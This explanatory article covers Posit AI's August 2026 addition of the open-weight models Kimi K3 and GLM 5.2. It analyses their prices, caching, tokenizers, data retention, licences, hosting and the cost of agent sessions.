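# Posit AI's addition of the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 (August 2026)

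## What Posit announced, and the terms needed to read it

On 10 August 2026 Posit, the US company behind the RStudio and Positron editors for data science, added two Chinese language models to Posit AI, its paid AI service. They are Kimi K3, by Moonshot AI, and GLM 5.2, by Z.ai. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights) and run them under a licence, usually without access to the training data. Since its launch, the service had relied on Anthropic's Claude models, which are proprietary. Anthropic does not publish their weights, and customers can use them only through services it authorises. Posit described the new models as much cheaper than the proprietary models they most resemble, a little rougher, and almost twice as fast as Anthropic's models.

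### Posit, Posit AI and Posit Assistant

Posit started in 2009 as RStudio and changed its name in 2022. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Posit's purpose is free software for data science and research. According to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), millions of people use its free tools and more than 10,000 customers pay for its professional ones. Most of them use the programming languages R and Python to analyse data in universities, companies and government.

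Two of Posit's products have similar names. Posit Assistant is an agent inside the editor. It passes the user's request to a language model, runs the model's code in the user's live R or Python session, and returns the results to the model. Posit AI is the subscription that supplies the models. Each works without the other. Users can connect Posit Assistant to Anthropic, OpenAI or Amazon Bedrock instead, and the tidyverse documentation for the R package ellmer includes a function that calls Posit AI from ordinary code, without an agent. Posit has since renamed the subscription Posit AI Pass.

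Posit AI's changelog (Posit, 2026) lists an invite-only beta in January 2026, a release to all RStudio users in March and general availability in April. *Introducing AI in RStudio* (Cheng, Rohrbaugh and Altman, 2026) announced the March release, with a price of $20 a month and Anthropic as the only model provider. Subscribers receive $15 of the $20 as credit for Posit Assistant. Posit charges use against this credit at the model provider's own rate plus 10 percent, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, so the credit lasts longer with a cheaper model.

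Posit had been looking for such a model since the spring. In *Posit AI is priced for the long run*, Couch and Altman (2026) wrote on 12 May that the company did not subsidise its prices, had been unable to compete on price with the big model providers, and was seriously considering open-weight models. A week later, *Gemma 4* (Couch, 2026) introduced a small open-weight model from Google at a tenth of the price of Claude Sonnet 4.6, alongside Claude Haiku 4.5 at a third of Sonnet's price and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.67 times. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 are therefore "two more" open-weight models in the August announcement. Couch also reported in May that a large majority of the users who shared their data stayed with Sonnet, the default, so a model's presence in the menu is weak evidence that many people use it.

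### The post of 10 August

Simon Couch, a software engineer on Posit's AI team, announced the two models on Posit's open-source blog. He called them "substantially cheaper" than the proprietary models they most resemble in use, though "a bit rougher on the edges". In Posit's internal testing, they streamed almost twice as many tokens per second as Anthropic's models. (A token, often part of a word, is the unit in which a model reads and writes text.) Couch gave no measurements behind the speed figure and no test scores for quality.

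He said Kimi K3 "feels somewhere between Opus 5 and Fable 5", Anthropic's strongest Claude models at the time, and he called it the most capable open-weight model available. He said GLM 5.2 feels like Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5 for agentic coding, where a model writes, runs and repairs code over many steps. It does less well at data analysis because it does not accept images and so cannot inspect a plot.

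Posit was open about the fact that this evidence is impressionistic. In a newsletter four days later, Posit (2026) compared the leading model families and described the comparison as "approximate and entirely vibes-based". It also called K3 and GLM 5.2 "exceptionally well-rounded and intuitive", a warmer description than "a bit rougher". Yet its most general advice was to start with the most expensive OpenAI or Anthropic model one can get, then try cheaper ones.

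Couch closed by warning that models would rotate through the service. In September, Posit added GLM 5.3 and GLM 5.3 Flash and retired Gemma 4. By the start of December, Posit's *Available models* no longer included GLM 5.2. It still included Kimi K3, along with a newer Kimi K3.1 Pro and a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

Posit repeated the announcement in its monthly newsletter of 2 September, which is probably why some accounts date it to September. The newsletter version is shorter and less exact. Posit (2026) left out the remark about rough edges and promised "lower cost-per-token rates", partly thanks to more efficient tokenizers. But K3 has the same price per token as Claude Sonnet 5, and a more efficient tokenizer reduces the number of tokens without changing the price per token.

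### Reading the price table

Couch's post lists six models. Prices are in US dollars per million tokens and include Posit's 10 percent.

| Model | Input | Output | Cached input | Cache write | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3.30 | $16.50 | $0.33 | $0.00 | 250,000 |
| GLM 5.2 | $1.54 | $4.84 | $0.154 | $0.00 | 256,000 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | $0.33 | $1.65 | $0.033 | $0.00 | 100,000 |
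| Claude Opus 5 | $5.50 | $27.50 | $0.55 | $6.875 | 1 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $3.30 | $16.50 | $0.33 | $4.125 | 1 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.10 | $5.50 | $0.11 | $1.375 | 200,000 |

Input is everything the model receives, and output is everything it writes. If spent only on output, the $15 monthly credit buys about 0.9 million tokens from K3 or 3.1 million from GLM 5.2.

Whether K3 is cheap depends on the model it is compared with. It costs 40 percent less per token than Opus 5, the lower of the two models Couch likened it to. (Fable 5, the upper one, is not in the table.) It costs the same per token as Sonnet 5 at that model's regular price of $3 for input and $15 for output, but Couch acknowledged in a footnote that Anthropic would be selling Sonnet 5 at a promotional $2 and $10 for a few more weeks. The case for calling GLM 5.2 cheap is stronger. Couch compared its price to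 that of Haiku 4.5, though its input costs 40 percent more than Haiku's and its output 12 percent less. Compared with Sonnet 5, which he said it resembles for coding, it costs about half as much for input and less than a third as much for output.

It is not certain which Claude models subscribers could choose that day. The table lists Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but Posit's changelog dates Sonnet 5's arrival to September and does not mention Opus 5.

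A **tokenizer** cuts text into tokens before a model processes it, and different models cut text differently. According to Couch, the Claude 5 models need about 35 percent more tokens per word than K3 or GLM 5.2. A document that comes to one million tokens in K3 would come to about 1.35 million in Sonnet 5. At the same listed price of $3.30 per million tokens, the input would cost $3.30 with K3 and about $4.46 with Sonnet 5. The 35 percent figure should be read with some care, because in its 14 August newsletter Posit cited Anthropic for the same figure in a different comparison, between the newer Claude tokenizer and its predecessor. Couch's figure does not apply to Haiku 4.5, which is not a Claude 5 model.

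**Caching.** A language model keeps no memory between messages. The agent therefore resends the conversation so far, including the results of any code it ran, each time the user sends a message, as Posit (2026) explained in a guide to monitoring costs. The company running the model can store this text to avoid processing it again. Text found in the store is called cached input, and for every model in the table it costs a tenth of the normal input price. Resending a 100,000-token conversation to K3 costs 33 cents without the cache and about 3 cents with it.

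The text is stored only temporarily. Posit's *Unfortunately, you need to care about token caching* (2026) gives the example of a user who goes to make coffee before replying to an agent. The stored text expires in the meantime, so the next request costs about a cent, roughly 16 times what it would have cost straight away.

Putting text into the store is a cache write. For the Claude models, this costs 25 percent more than ordinary input. The $0.00 for K3 and GLM 5.2 means that there is no surcharge, and the user pays the normal input price for new text. Couch cautioned that Posit cannot guarantee that stored text will still be there after any given delay. He also said that, in practice, text was found in the cache slightly less often in conversations with the new models than in those with Claude. This reduces the saving, but he did not say by how much.

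The **context window** is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Kimi K3 supports a million, but Posit capped it at 250,000 "to ensure we have enough capacity". That is a quarter of what Sonnet 5 offers at the same price. The loss may be small inside Posit Assistant, where, according to Posit's FAQ, the agent automatically condenses a session's history before it reaches 200,000 tokens. If that rule already applied in August, few users would have come near the cap. The cap matters more to people who call the service from their own code.

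A **harness** is the software that gives a model instructions, tools and files, and so turns it into an agent. Posit Assistant, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are all harnesses. The same model can get quite different results in different harnesses. In October, Posit (2026) ran the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 34 software engineering tasks. The model solved 24 in Posit Assistant, for $12.72, and 17 in Claude Code, for $13.20. The size of the gap is uncertain because Posit was testing its own product on a small set of tasks, but any model's score depends partly on the harness it ran in.

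Kimi K3 seems especially sensitive here. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) warns that output may become "highly unstable" if the harness does not pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it, or if a user switches to K3 partway through a session begun with another model. Posit Assistant allows such switches, as Couch mentioned in May, but his August post has no advice about the risk.

### The developers, and the words "open weights"

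Moonshot AI is a Chinese startup that develops the Kimi models. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) reports that the company unveiled K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 17 July 2026 and promised to release its weights by 27 July.

The Chinese company Z.ai develops the GLM models. It released GLM 5.2 on 13 June 2026, at first only to subscribers of its coding plan. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) ranked Z.ai and Moonshot highest in reputation among Chinese open-weight developers.

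Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after K3's launch because demand had outrun its computing capacity. With a proprietary model, customers would have had to wait. Once a model's weights are out, other companies can run it on their own machines and sell access to it. GitHub (2026) began offering K3 in its Copilot coding assistant on 6 August, four days before Posit, using servers run by the inference host Fireworks AI. Posit buys its capacity for K3 and the GLM models from Baseten, another inference host.

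Couch's post calls K3 and GLM 5.2 "open weights models" throughout, but does not name their developers, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, or mention China. Posit named Z.ai in the newsletter four days later, and its list of models now names both developers, also without mentioning China. Couch told readers that Posit would not store their conversations unless they had opted in, a policy that concerns the user, Posit and the host.

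## Open weights: who may run the models and where the data goes

When a Posit AI subscriber chooses one of the Chinese models, the prompt goes to Posit and then to Baseten, a US company that runs its own copy of the weights. Posit can therefore sell access to the models without sending its customers' data to the developers, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

### The path of a prompt

When an analyst working in RStudio asks Posit Assistant to explain an odd pattern in a data set, the agent builds a request from the question, the conversation so far, and relevant file contents and details of the R session. If Posit AI supplies the model, the request goes to Posit first. If the analyst instead connects the agent to another provider with their own key, the editor contacts that provider directly and Posit receives nothing, according to Posit's *Privacy & terms*.

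Posit charges the request against the analyst's credit and passes it on. Requests for Claude go to Anthropic, and requests for the Kimi and GLM models go to Baseten. Couch did not name a host in the August post, but Posit now does in its documentation. Baseten probably hosted K3 and GLM 5.2 from the first day, because Posit and Baseten were already working together. A case study by Baseten describes how it hosts Next Edit Suggestions, the part of Posit AI that predicts a user's next edit.

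Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3* describes the next steps. Software in front of the model formats the request for the model and splits it into tokens. A router then looks for a copy of the model that still has the earlier conversation in its cache. That copy generates the answer, and the software turns it back into text. The answer returns through Posit to the editor. If the agent runs code from the answer, the results take the same path, so one question can lead to many round trips, each carrying more of the data.

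The model's developer receives nothing at any of these steps. The weights are a file of numbers that a host can run without contacting the developer. Anara's *Models built in China, hosted in the US*, a help page from a software company that also offers Kimi and GLM models, compares the weights to a published recipe book that people cook from in their own kitchens.

Moonshot worked with Baseten before the launch and supplied the weights early. It also runs the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of tests that hosts use to check that they are running the model correctly. Baseten does not mention using customers' conversations in these tests. Moonshot could see a prompt if Posit or Baseten passed it on. A prompt could also reach Moonshot indirectly, because the agent runs code that the model writes, and that code can contact an outside server.

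### What Posit and Baseten keep

By default, Posit keeps only basic operational data, without prompts or answers, for 30 days. If users opt in to the storage of conversations, Posit may keep records of their sessions for up to five years and train models on them. Users make this choice when they create an account and can change it later. Testers in the January beta did not have this choice, and Posit (2026) told anyone who objected to this use of their content not to use the service.

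That setting controls only what Posit keeps. To limit what the host keeps, Posit relies on a **zero data retention** agreement, under which the host discards prompts and answers once it has responded. The host may still keep data to comply with the law or combat misuse.

Such a promise probably still allows the host to keep text in memory briefly after an answer, as caching requires. In its *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), Baseten undertakes not to save the personal data in prompts and answers to "persistent storage", and it describes its cache as memory set aside between requests. The addendum also bars Baseten from training models on customers' personal data. These are Baseten's standard terms, however, and Posit may have negotiated its own.

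Posit's statements about zero retention are not fully consistent. In its March terms, Posit (2026) said it had zero-retention agreements with its model providers and mentioned no exceptions. In the terms of 16 November, Posit (2026) claimed them only for "some (though not all) models" and referred readers to the FAQ. In the FAQ, however, Posit says the agreements cover every model it offers, including the Kimi and GLM models hosted by Baseten. K3 is therefore very likely covered, but Posit adds in the November terms that this information may change, which makes the assurance weaker than it was in March.

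Posit's terms forbid users to enter highly sensitive data, such as health information, financial information or government identification numbers, whichever model they choose. The service is therefore unsuitable for confidential records, even with zero retention. An analyst in a hospital or a bank may be unable to use Posit AI for this reason, regardless of the model's origin.

### The developer's country, the host and the law

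A model's country of origin does not determine who runs it or which law protects the data. For example, when a consumer in France uses K3 through Posit AI, Baseten, a Delaware corporation with offices in San Francisco, runs a model that a Chinese company trained. Massachusetts law governs the consumer's contract with Posit, although mandatory French consumer law may also apply. Where EU data protection law covers a transfer of personal data to Baseten, Baseten's standard terms incorporate the contract clauses that the European Commission has approved for such transfers. US authorities can make legal demands of Baseten, as they can of any American company.

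The location of the machines is less certain. Vercel's *Kimi K3 and Kimi K3 Fast with ZDR and US-based providers* lists Baseten among the hosts for customers who need US infrastructure. But Baseten says it serves K3 from several regions and through several cloud companies. Posit does not say in its FAQ or terms which country its subscribers' requests are processed in. Baseten's public list of subprocessors (outside companies that handle customers' data on its behalf) may not show this either, because Baseten leaves out infrastructure companies that have no logical access to the data.

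Moonshot, the developer of K3, also sells access to the model. Customers of that service send every prompt to Moonshot and depend on its promises about what happens to the prompts. Opper, a company that resells access to many models, says on its page *Moonshot AI* that the Singapore company Moonshot AI PTE. LTD. operates the service, uses infrastructure around the world, and does not guarantee that data will stay in the EU.

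At least one company charges more for K3 when it runs in the United States with zero data retention. NinjaCat's *Opus 5 and Kimi 3 models in Agent Builder* (2026) announced two versions for customers who build AI agents with its software, and "Kimi 3 (US)" costs 10 percent more than plain "Kimi 3". On Moonshot's own prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 10 percent would be 30 cents and $1.50. NinjaCat does not say where the cheaper version runs, and the surcharge covers both location and zero retention, so the price of each alone is unknown.

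Other customers could avoid Moonshot's servers without paying extra. On the day Moonshot released the weights, the software developer Simon Willison counted seven providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and most charged exactly what Moonshot did (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Posit charges Moonshot's price for K3 plus its usual 10 percent, so its subscribers pay nothing extra for an American host.

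### What the licences require

Z.ai released GLM 5.2 under the MIT License, a very permissive licence common for ordinary software. The licence file in *GLM-5.2* (2026) uses Z.ai's other name, Zhipu. Anyone may use, change and sell the model as long as copies include the copyright and licence notice. Baseten and Posit don't need Z.ai's consent, however large they become.

Moonshot has moved away from this approach in two steps. For Kimi K2, in July 2025, it added one condition for very large products to the MIT licence text, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* reproduces in full. For K3 it wrote its own licence, with a further condition for companies that host models. Willison noted that Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight" and does not claim the licence is open source.

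| Licence | Separate agreement with the developer | Display of the model's name |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 (MIT) | Never | Never |
| Kimi K2 (modified MIT) | Never | Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Kimi K3 (Kimi K3 License) | Model-hosting businesses with total revenue above $20 million in any 12 months | Same thresholds as K2 |

Under Moonshot AI's published text, the $20 million in the middle column is the combined revenue of a company and its affiliates from all sources, not just sales of K3. A cloud company that earns $25 million from other products and sells access to models would therefore need an agreement before earning anything from K3. The condition applies to what Moonshot calls "Model as a Service", meaning access to a model that gives outsiders meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. The blog Interconnected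 called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

Baseten sells this kind of access, so it needs an agreement if its revenue is above the threshold. It had early access to the weights, which shows that it was cooperating with Moonshot, but its launch post does not mention an agreement. Together AI, another US host, announced a formal partnership with Moonshot that covers K3 and all of Moonshot's future open-weight models.

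Posit probably does not need its own agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot's definition excludes end-user products that contain the model only within particular features or harnesses, which describes Posit Assistant well. The exclusion fits less well when subscribers call Posit AI from their own code, because they then control the input directly. But Moonshot also exempts the "mere relaying of requests to models hosted by others", and Posit relays these requests to Baseten. Moonshot could argue that metering and reselling access goes beyond relaying. These distinctions would not matter if Baseten is one of Moonshot's "certified inference partners", because the licence exempts anyone who uses K3 through such a partner from both conditions. Baseten does not say in its post whether it is one.

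The duty to display the name "Kimi K3" is unlikely to affect Posit. At $20 a month, Posit AI would need more than a million subscribers to pass $20 million in monthly revenue, not counting purchases of extra credit. Posit also already shows the name in its list of models.

The K3 licence gives Moonshot some control over which large companies may host the model. It does not specify what a separate agreement must contain, how long it lasts or what it costs. If Moonshot and a host had a dispute, the host's customers might have to move to another host, even though the weights would still be available to download. Z.ai has no comparable control over hosts of GLM 5.2.

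### Why few users can run K3 themselves

Moonshot exempts internal use from both special conditions, so a university could run K3 for its own staff without asking Moonshot, whatever its revenue. Every prompt could stay on the university's own machines, but the hardware needed to run K3 is an obstacle.

Moonshot trained K3 to work with most of its 2.8 trillion parameters stored in four bits (half a byte) each. If all of them were stored that way, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. Some parts of the model need greater precision, and Willison gives the full download as 1.56 terabytes. A laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory could hold about 4 percent of it.

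K3 is a **mixture-of-experts** model, which means that most of its parameters are divided into blocks called experts, and only a few experts process each token. According to Moonshot AI's model card, K3 selects 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This greatly reduces the computation but not the memory required, because the machine must keep every expert ready in case the next token needs it.

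Baseten needs eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips to hold one copy of K3. Each chip must store almost 200 gigabytes of weights, plus the data for users' conversations. Baseten installs these chips in racks of 72, so each rack holds nine copies. Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on systems with 64 or more accelerators (chips of this kind). Eight are enough to run the model, but Moonshot AI probably recommends more because larger systems can serve many users at once efficiently.

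Running the model correctly takes further work. Baseten worked with the teams behind vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running models, to support K3's new architecture. In Baseten's experience, most quality problems come from the software that handles requests and answers, especially when a model calls tools, so two hosts can get different results from the same weights.

Posit Assistant can also use models on the user's own computer through Ollama or LM Studio, so prompts need not leave the machine. This is practical for small open-weight models, but nearly everyone who uses K3 depends on a host and on the capacity that a company like Posit buys from it. Baseten offers K3's full context window, so the shorter window in Posit AI is Posit's choice.

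## Cost: from the price of a token to the price of a task

In Posit's August price table, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 have the same price per token. K3 could still be the cheaper choice if it matched a model more expensive than Sonnet 5, or if it did the same work with fewer billable tokens. Posit argued both, saying that K3 is similar to Opus 5 and Fable 5 and that per-token prices understate the saving.

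Sonnet 5's planned price rise to K3's level of $3 for input and $15 for output never took effect. On 10 August, the day of Posit's post, Anthropic made the promotional price of $2 for input and $10 for output permanent, according to the changelog in its *Claude Sonnet 5*. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), the rate card that applied from 31 August, also lists the lower price. K3 therefore costs 50 percent more per token than Sonnet 5, before Posit's 10 percent.

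### The price of one session

The bill for a piece of work with an agent has three parts:

cost = (new input × its price) + (cached input × its price) + (output × its price)

Token counts depend on the model's tokenizer. For Claude models, new input costs the cache-write price because the agent caches it for the next request.

Suppose an analyst's work on a data set takes 20 requests to the model. Each request adds 5,000 tokens of new material, such as a question, a file or the results of code, and the model writes 1,000 tokens in reply. That makes 100,000 new tokens and 20,000 output tokens, measured with K3's tokenizer. The agent also resends everything that came before, which is 5,000 tokens with the second request, 10,000 with the third, and 95,000 with the last. These add up to 950,000, or roughly one million, cached tokens.

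Real agents use tokens in similar proportions. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that about 87 percent of agents' tokens are cached input, 12 percent new input and 1 percent output, compared with 89, 9 and 2 percent in this session.

The table applies Posit's August prices to the session, with one million cached tokens. The second Sonnet 5 row uses Anthropic's permanent price plus Posit's 10 percent. The table uses Posit's estimate that Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 need 35 percent more tokens than K3. Haiku 4.5 needs no adjustment because it has an older tokenizer.

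| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $0.33 | $0.33 | $0.33 | $0.99 |
| GLM 5.2 | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.14 | $0.11 | $0.11 | $0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, August table | $0.56 | $0.45 | $0.45 | $1.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, permanent price | $0.37 | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.97 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.93 | $0.74 | $0.74 | $2.41 |

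(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

At the prices in Posit's table, Sonnet 5 costs 46 cents more than K3, even though the two models have the same price per token. The cache-write surcharge accounts for 8 cents and the tokenizer for the other 38. At its permanent price, Sonnet 5 is 2 cents cheaper than K3. With OpenRouter's mix of tokens, the two also cost about the same, at roughly 85 cents per million tokens.

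Subscribers may never have paid the higher Sonnet price, since Posit's changelog dates Sonnet 5's arrival to September, after Anthropic's decision.

K3's saving over Opus 5 is much more secure. The session costs 59 percent less with K3, and would still cost 45 percent less if the two models counted tokens the same way. So the claim that K3 is "substantially cheaper" depends on whether it can replace Opus 5.

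GLM 5.2 costs slightly more than Haiku 4.5 in this session, even though its output is cheaper, because agents read far more than they write. It would cost less than Haiku only if the model wrote more than about 92,000 tokens instead of 20,000. But Posit likened GLM 5.2's coding to that of Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.6. The session costs less than half as much with GLM 5.2 as with Sonnet 5, even at Sonnet's lower price. Opus 4.6 has the same listed price as Opus 5 and uses the older tokenizer, so the session would cost about $1.79 with it, more than four times as much as with GLM 5.2.

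The 35 percent adjustment is an approximation. Anthropic put the increase over its earlier tokenizer at up to 35 percent in one version of its documentation and at about 30 percent, varying with the content, in another. Willison (2026) found that Sonnet 5 needed 42 percent more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 for the English text of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 27 percent more for a long Python file, and only 1 percent more for the Declaration in Chinese.

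Posit's figure implies that K3 splits text into roughly as many tokens as the older Claude models do. If so, the session would cost about $0.91 with Sonnet 5 if it were all Python code and $1.02 if it were all English prose, compared with $0.99 with K3. An analyst's session mixes code, prose and printed tables, so neither model is reliably cheaper.

### When the cache misses

The calculation assumes that all the earlier text is still in the host's cache. If 1 percent of K3's million cached tokens are missing, the user pays the full input price for them and the session costs 3 cents more.

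In May, when Claude was the only model family in Posit Assistant, Couch and Altman reported that more than 90 percent of the tokens that could come from the cache did. In August, Posit described the rate for the new models as slightly lower. At the prices in Posit's table, K3 would lose its cost advantage over Sonnet 5 if it missed on 15 percent more of the cached tokens than Sonnet did, and over Opus 5 if it missed on about 48 percent more than Opus did. "Slightly" probably means a few percentage points, which would leave K3 much cheaper than Opus 5 but more expensive than Sonnet 5 at Sonnet's real price.

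The choice of host can make a bigger difference. According to OpenRouter, the median host took 44 percent of agents' input from the cache in January 2026 and 85 percent in September. The K3 session would cost $1.18 at 85 percent. At 44 percent it would cost $2.52, slightly more than Opus 5 with a well-functioning cache. An open-weight model with a low price per token could therefore have been a poor bargain at the start of the year because its host took too little input from the cache.

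Hosts also set different prices for cached text. For GLM 5.2, Tencent Cloud, part of the Chinese company Tencent, charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Posit's prices are exactly these plus its 10 percent. But Tencent Cloud charges $0.26 per million cached input tokens, while Posit charges $0.154, so the session would cost $0.49 there, about a fifth more than with Posit.

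Claude users lose cached text too. According to its *Pricing* page, Anthropic keeps the text for five minutes, or for an hour if the customer pays double the normal input price to store it. After a longer break, a Sonnet 5 user pays the cache-write price again, which is 12.5 times the price of reading cached text. If both models missed the cache equally often, K3 would be cheaper once misses exceeded about 6 percent.

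Users can lower these costs by keeping conversations short. With K3, one conversation of 40 requests like those above costs about $2.61, while two separate conversations of 20 requests cost $1.95 in total, as long as the second does not need the history of the first. Doubling the length of a conversation roughly quadruples the cached tokens. In November, Posit advised users to condense a long conversation or start a new one at a natural stopping point. Posit Assistant marks the size of a conversation with a coloured dot and shows the estimated cost of each turn and of the whole conversation, so subscribers can compare models on their own work.

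### Do the models write equally much?

The session also assumes that every model needs the same number of requests and writes equally long answers, which is often wrong. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and users pay for this text too. When Willison asked GPT-6.2 Sol for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, the drawing cost 2.41 cents at high effort and 13.69 cents at maximum effort, with the same prompt and price per token.

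Latitude's August 2026 coding benchmark avoids the assumption by measuring the cost of each solved task. Latitude, a company whose software records the work of AI agents, first ran five proprietary models on 410 coding tasks. It then put K3 through the parts that had separated those models. One part consisted of hard bugs for which the agent had a test suite to check its work against, and K3 solved all 18 of its runs there. The cost per solved task on the hard bugs was:

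| Model | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.010 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.049 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.050 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.056 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.144 |

K3 cost 12 percent more than Sonnet 5 and 61 percent less than Opus 4.8, which has the same listed price as Opus 5. The differences were similar in the worked session, where K3 was 2 percent more expensive than Sonnet 5 at its permanent price and 59 percent cheaper than Opus 5. K3 therefore does not seem to have lost its price advantage on this kind of task by writing much more than the Claude models, although other combinations of answer length and caching could produce the same ratios. Eighteen short repairs costing a few cents each are also weak evidence of what an afternoon of data analysis would cost.

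The cheapest model in Latitude's test was OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost less than a fifth as much per solved task as K3. OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80 percent on 30 July, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. Posit AI did not offer Luna, but Posit Assistant users can connect their own OpenAI account. For bugs that come with tests, a developer who cared only about cost would have had no reason to choose a Chinese model.

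In *Just pick the smarter model*, Goedecke (2026) argues more generally against choosing a model by its price per token, since customers pay for tokens but want a solution. A model that costs five times as much per token but needs only a tenth of the tokens halves the bill. Goedecke adds that there are often deeper problems behind the stated one, such as an overloaded database behind a failed sign-up, and that only a stronger model will find them. He makes an exception for batch data processing and large mechanical rewrites. Classifying thousands of survey answers with the same short prompt falls under this exception.

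His figures are illustrative, not measured. To match K3's price in the example session, Opus 5 would have to use only 41 percent as many tokens as K3. If only the length of the answers differed, K3 could write about five times as much as Opus 5 before it cost more. Gaps this large are possible on a hard problem where the weaker model keeps trying without making progress, but they are less likely on routine work that both models complete at the first attempt.

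An analyst can also try K3 first and switch to Opus 5 if K3 fails. On the session's figures, this saves money if K3 succeeds more than about 41 percent of the time. The calculation leaves out the analyst's time, which is usually worth far more than the dollar or two saved. It also assumes that the analyst notices when K3 fails, but a plausible wrong result is easy to miss.

Broader evidence on total cost favours K3. In the autumn, Willison reproduced a chart from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showing the cost of running its full set of benchmarks on each model at a high or maximum effort setting. K3 cost $3,658, Claude Sonnet 5.5 $7,260 and Claude Opus 5.5 $8,708. GLM 5.3, the successor to GLM 5.2, cost $2,503. Sonnet 5.5 is a third cheaper than K3 per token but cost about twice as much to run, so it must have used about three times as many tokens. The tokenizer explains only part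 of this difference, and most of the rest probably came from extra reasoning and steps.

This result supports Goedecke's premise that token price is a poor guide to total cost, but here the model that was cheaper per token cost more overall. Artificial Analysis included the cost of unsolved tasks and ran the Claude models at maximum effort, which many users would not choose for everyday work. The chart therefore shows a larger gap than an ordinary subscriber would see.

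In May, Posit (2026) observed that most recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI cost more to run through the same benchmarks than their direct predecessors. In August, Posit called the Claude models "increasingly token-hungry" and reported that many of its staff still preferred Opus 4.6 for daily work, partly because it was cheaper in practice than Opus 5. Kristensen and Klicius (2026) warn in *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* that shorter outputs can cost more over a complete coding task. For instance, a brief reply may lead to another request.

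### Tight budgets and the choice of harness

Posit said in October that it had heard from organisations with tight AI budgets, from academics who pay out of their own pockets, and from many others surprised by how fast costs add up. The $15 of monthly credit in a Posit AI subscription covers about 15 sessions like the one above with K3, 37 with GLM 5.2 and 6 with Opus 5.

However, switching would save money only for subscribers who buy extra credit. Couch and Altman wrote in May that the included credit lasted most users a full month, even with Claude models. These subscribers pay $20 whichever model they choose, but a cheaper one would let them do more work, or use something closer to Opus, without running out of credit.

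The harness changes the cost too. Posit compared its own agent with Claude Code and Codex on bluffbench2, a benchmark Posit built to test whether agents notice subtle problems in data. Each comparison used the same model in different harnesses.

| Model and harness | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Posit Assistant | 42% | $6.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code | 42% | $8.24 |
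| GPT-6.1 Sol in Posit Assistant | 17% | $4.46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 12% | $5.92 |

Posit Assistant was 18 percent cheaper than Claude Code and 25 percent cheaper than Codex. Both competitors ran R through scripts in these tests. When Posit gave them a persistent R session like the one its own agent uses, their costs fell to $7.27 and $5.77, but so did their scores.

The text that a harness sends with every request is part of the explanation. Posit says that each of the three agents gives the model thousands of tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and that its own agent is more succinct. With K3, sending 10,000 tokens of instructions in each of 20 requests would cost about 10 cents even with perfect caching, or a tenth of the cost of the worked session.

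On the 34 software engineering tasks described earlier, the savings were smaller, at 4 percent against Claude Code and 12 percent against Codex. But the cost per solved task differed more with Sonnet 5.5, at $0.53 in Posit Assistant and $0.78 in Claude Code. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it was $0.56 in Posit Assistant and close to that in Codex, at $0.59.

Posit was again testing its own product, though it published the full logs. The test did not include K3 or GLM 5.2, so the size of the effect for them is unknown. The 18 percent saving from the harness is far larger than the 2 percent difference between K3 and Sonnet 5 in the worked session. Someone choosing between those two models to save money might save more by comparing harnesses.

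### Prices by December 2026

Anthropic has since made its models cheaper, especially for agents. It had made its first large cut to cached input by 31 August, when the rate card listed $1.00 per million cached tokens for Fable 5 and $0.25 for the newer Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 followed, with cached input at a twentieth of the normal input price instead of a tenth. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists cached input at $0.20, input at $8 and output at $40, with the last two down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1.

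The table shows the cost of the same session at the developers' own rates, without Posit's 10 percent. It assumes that the newer Claude models still need 35 percent more tokens than K3.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | about $0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.74 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $0.90 |
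| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $1.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $2.70 |

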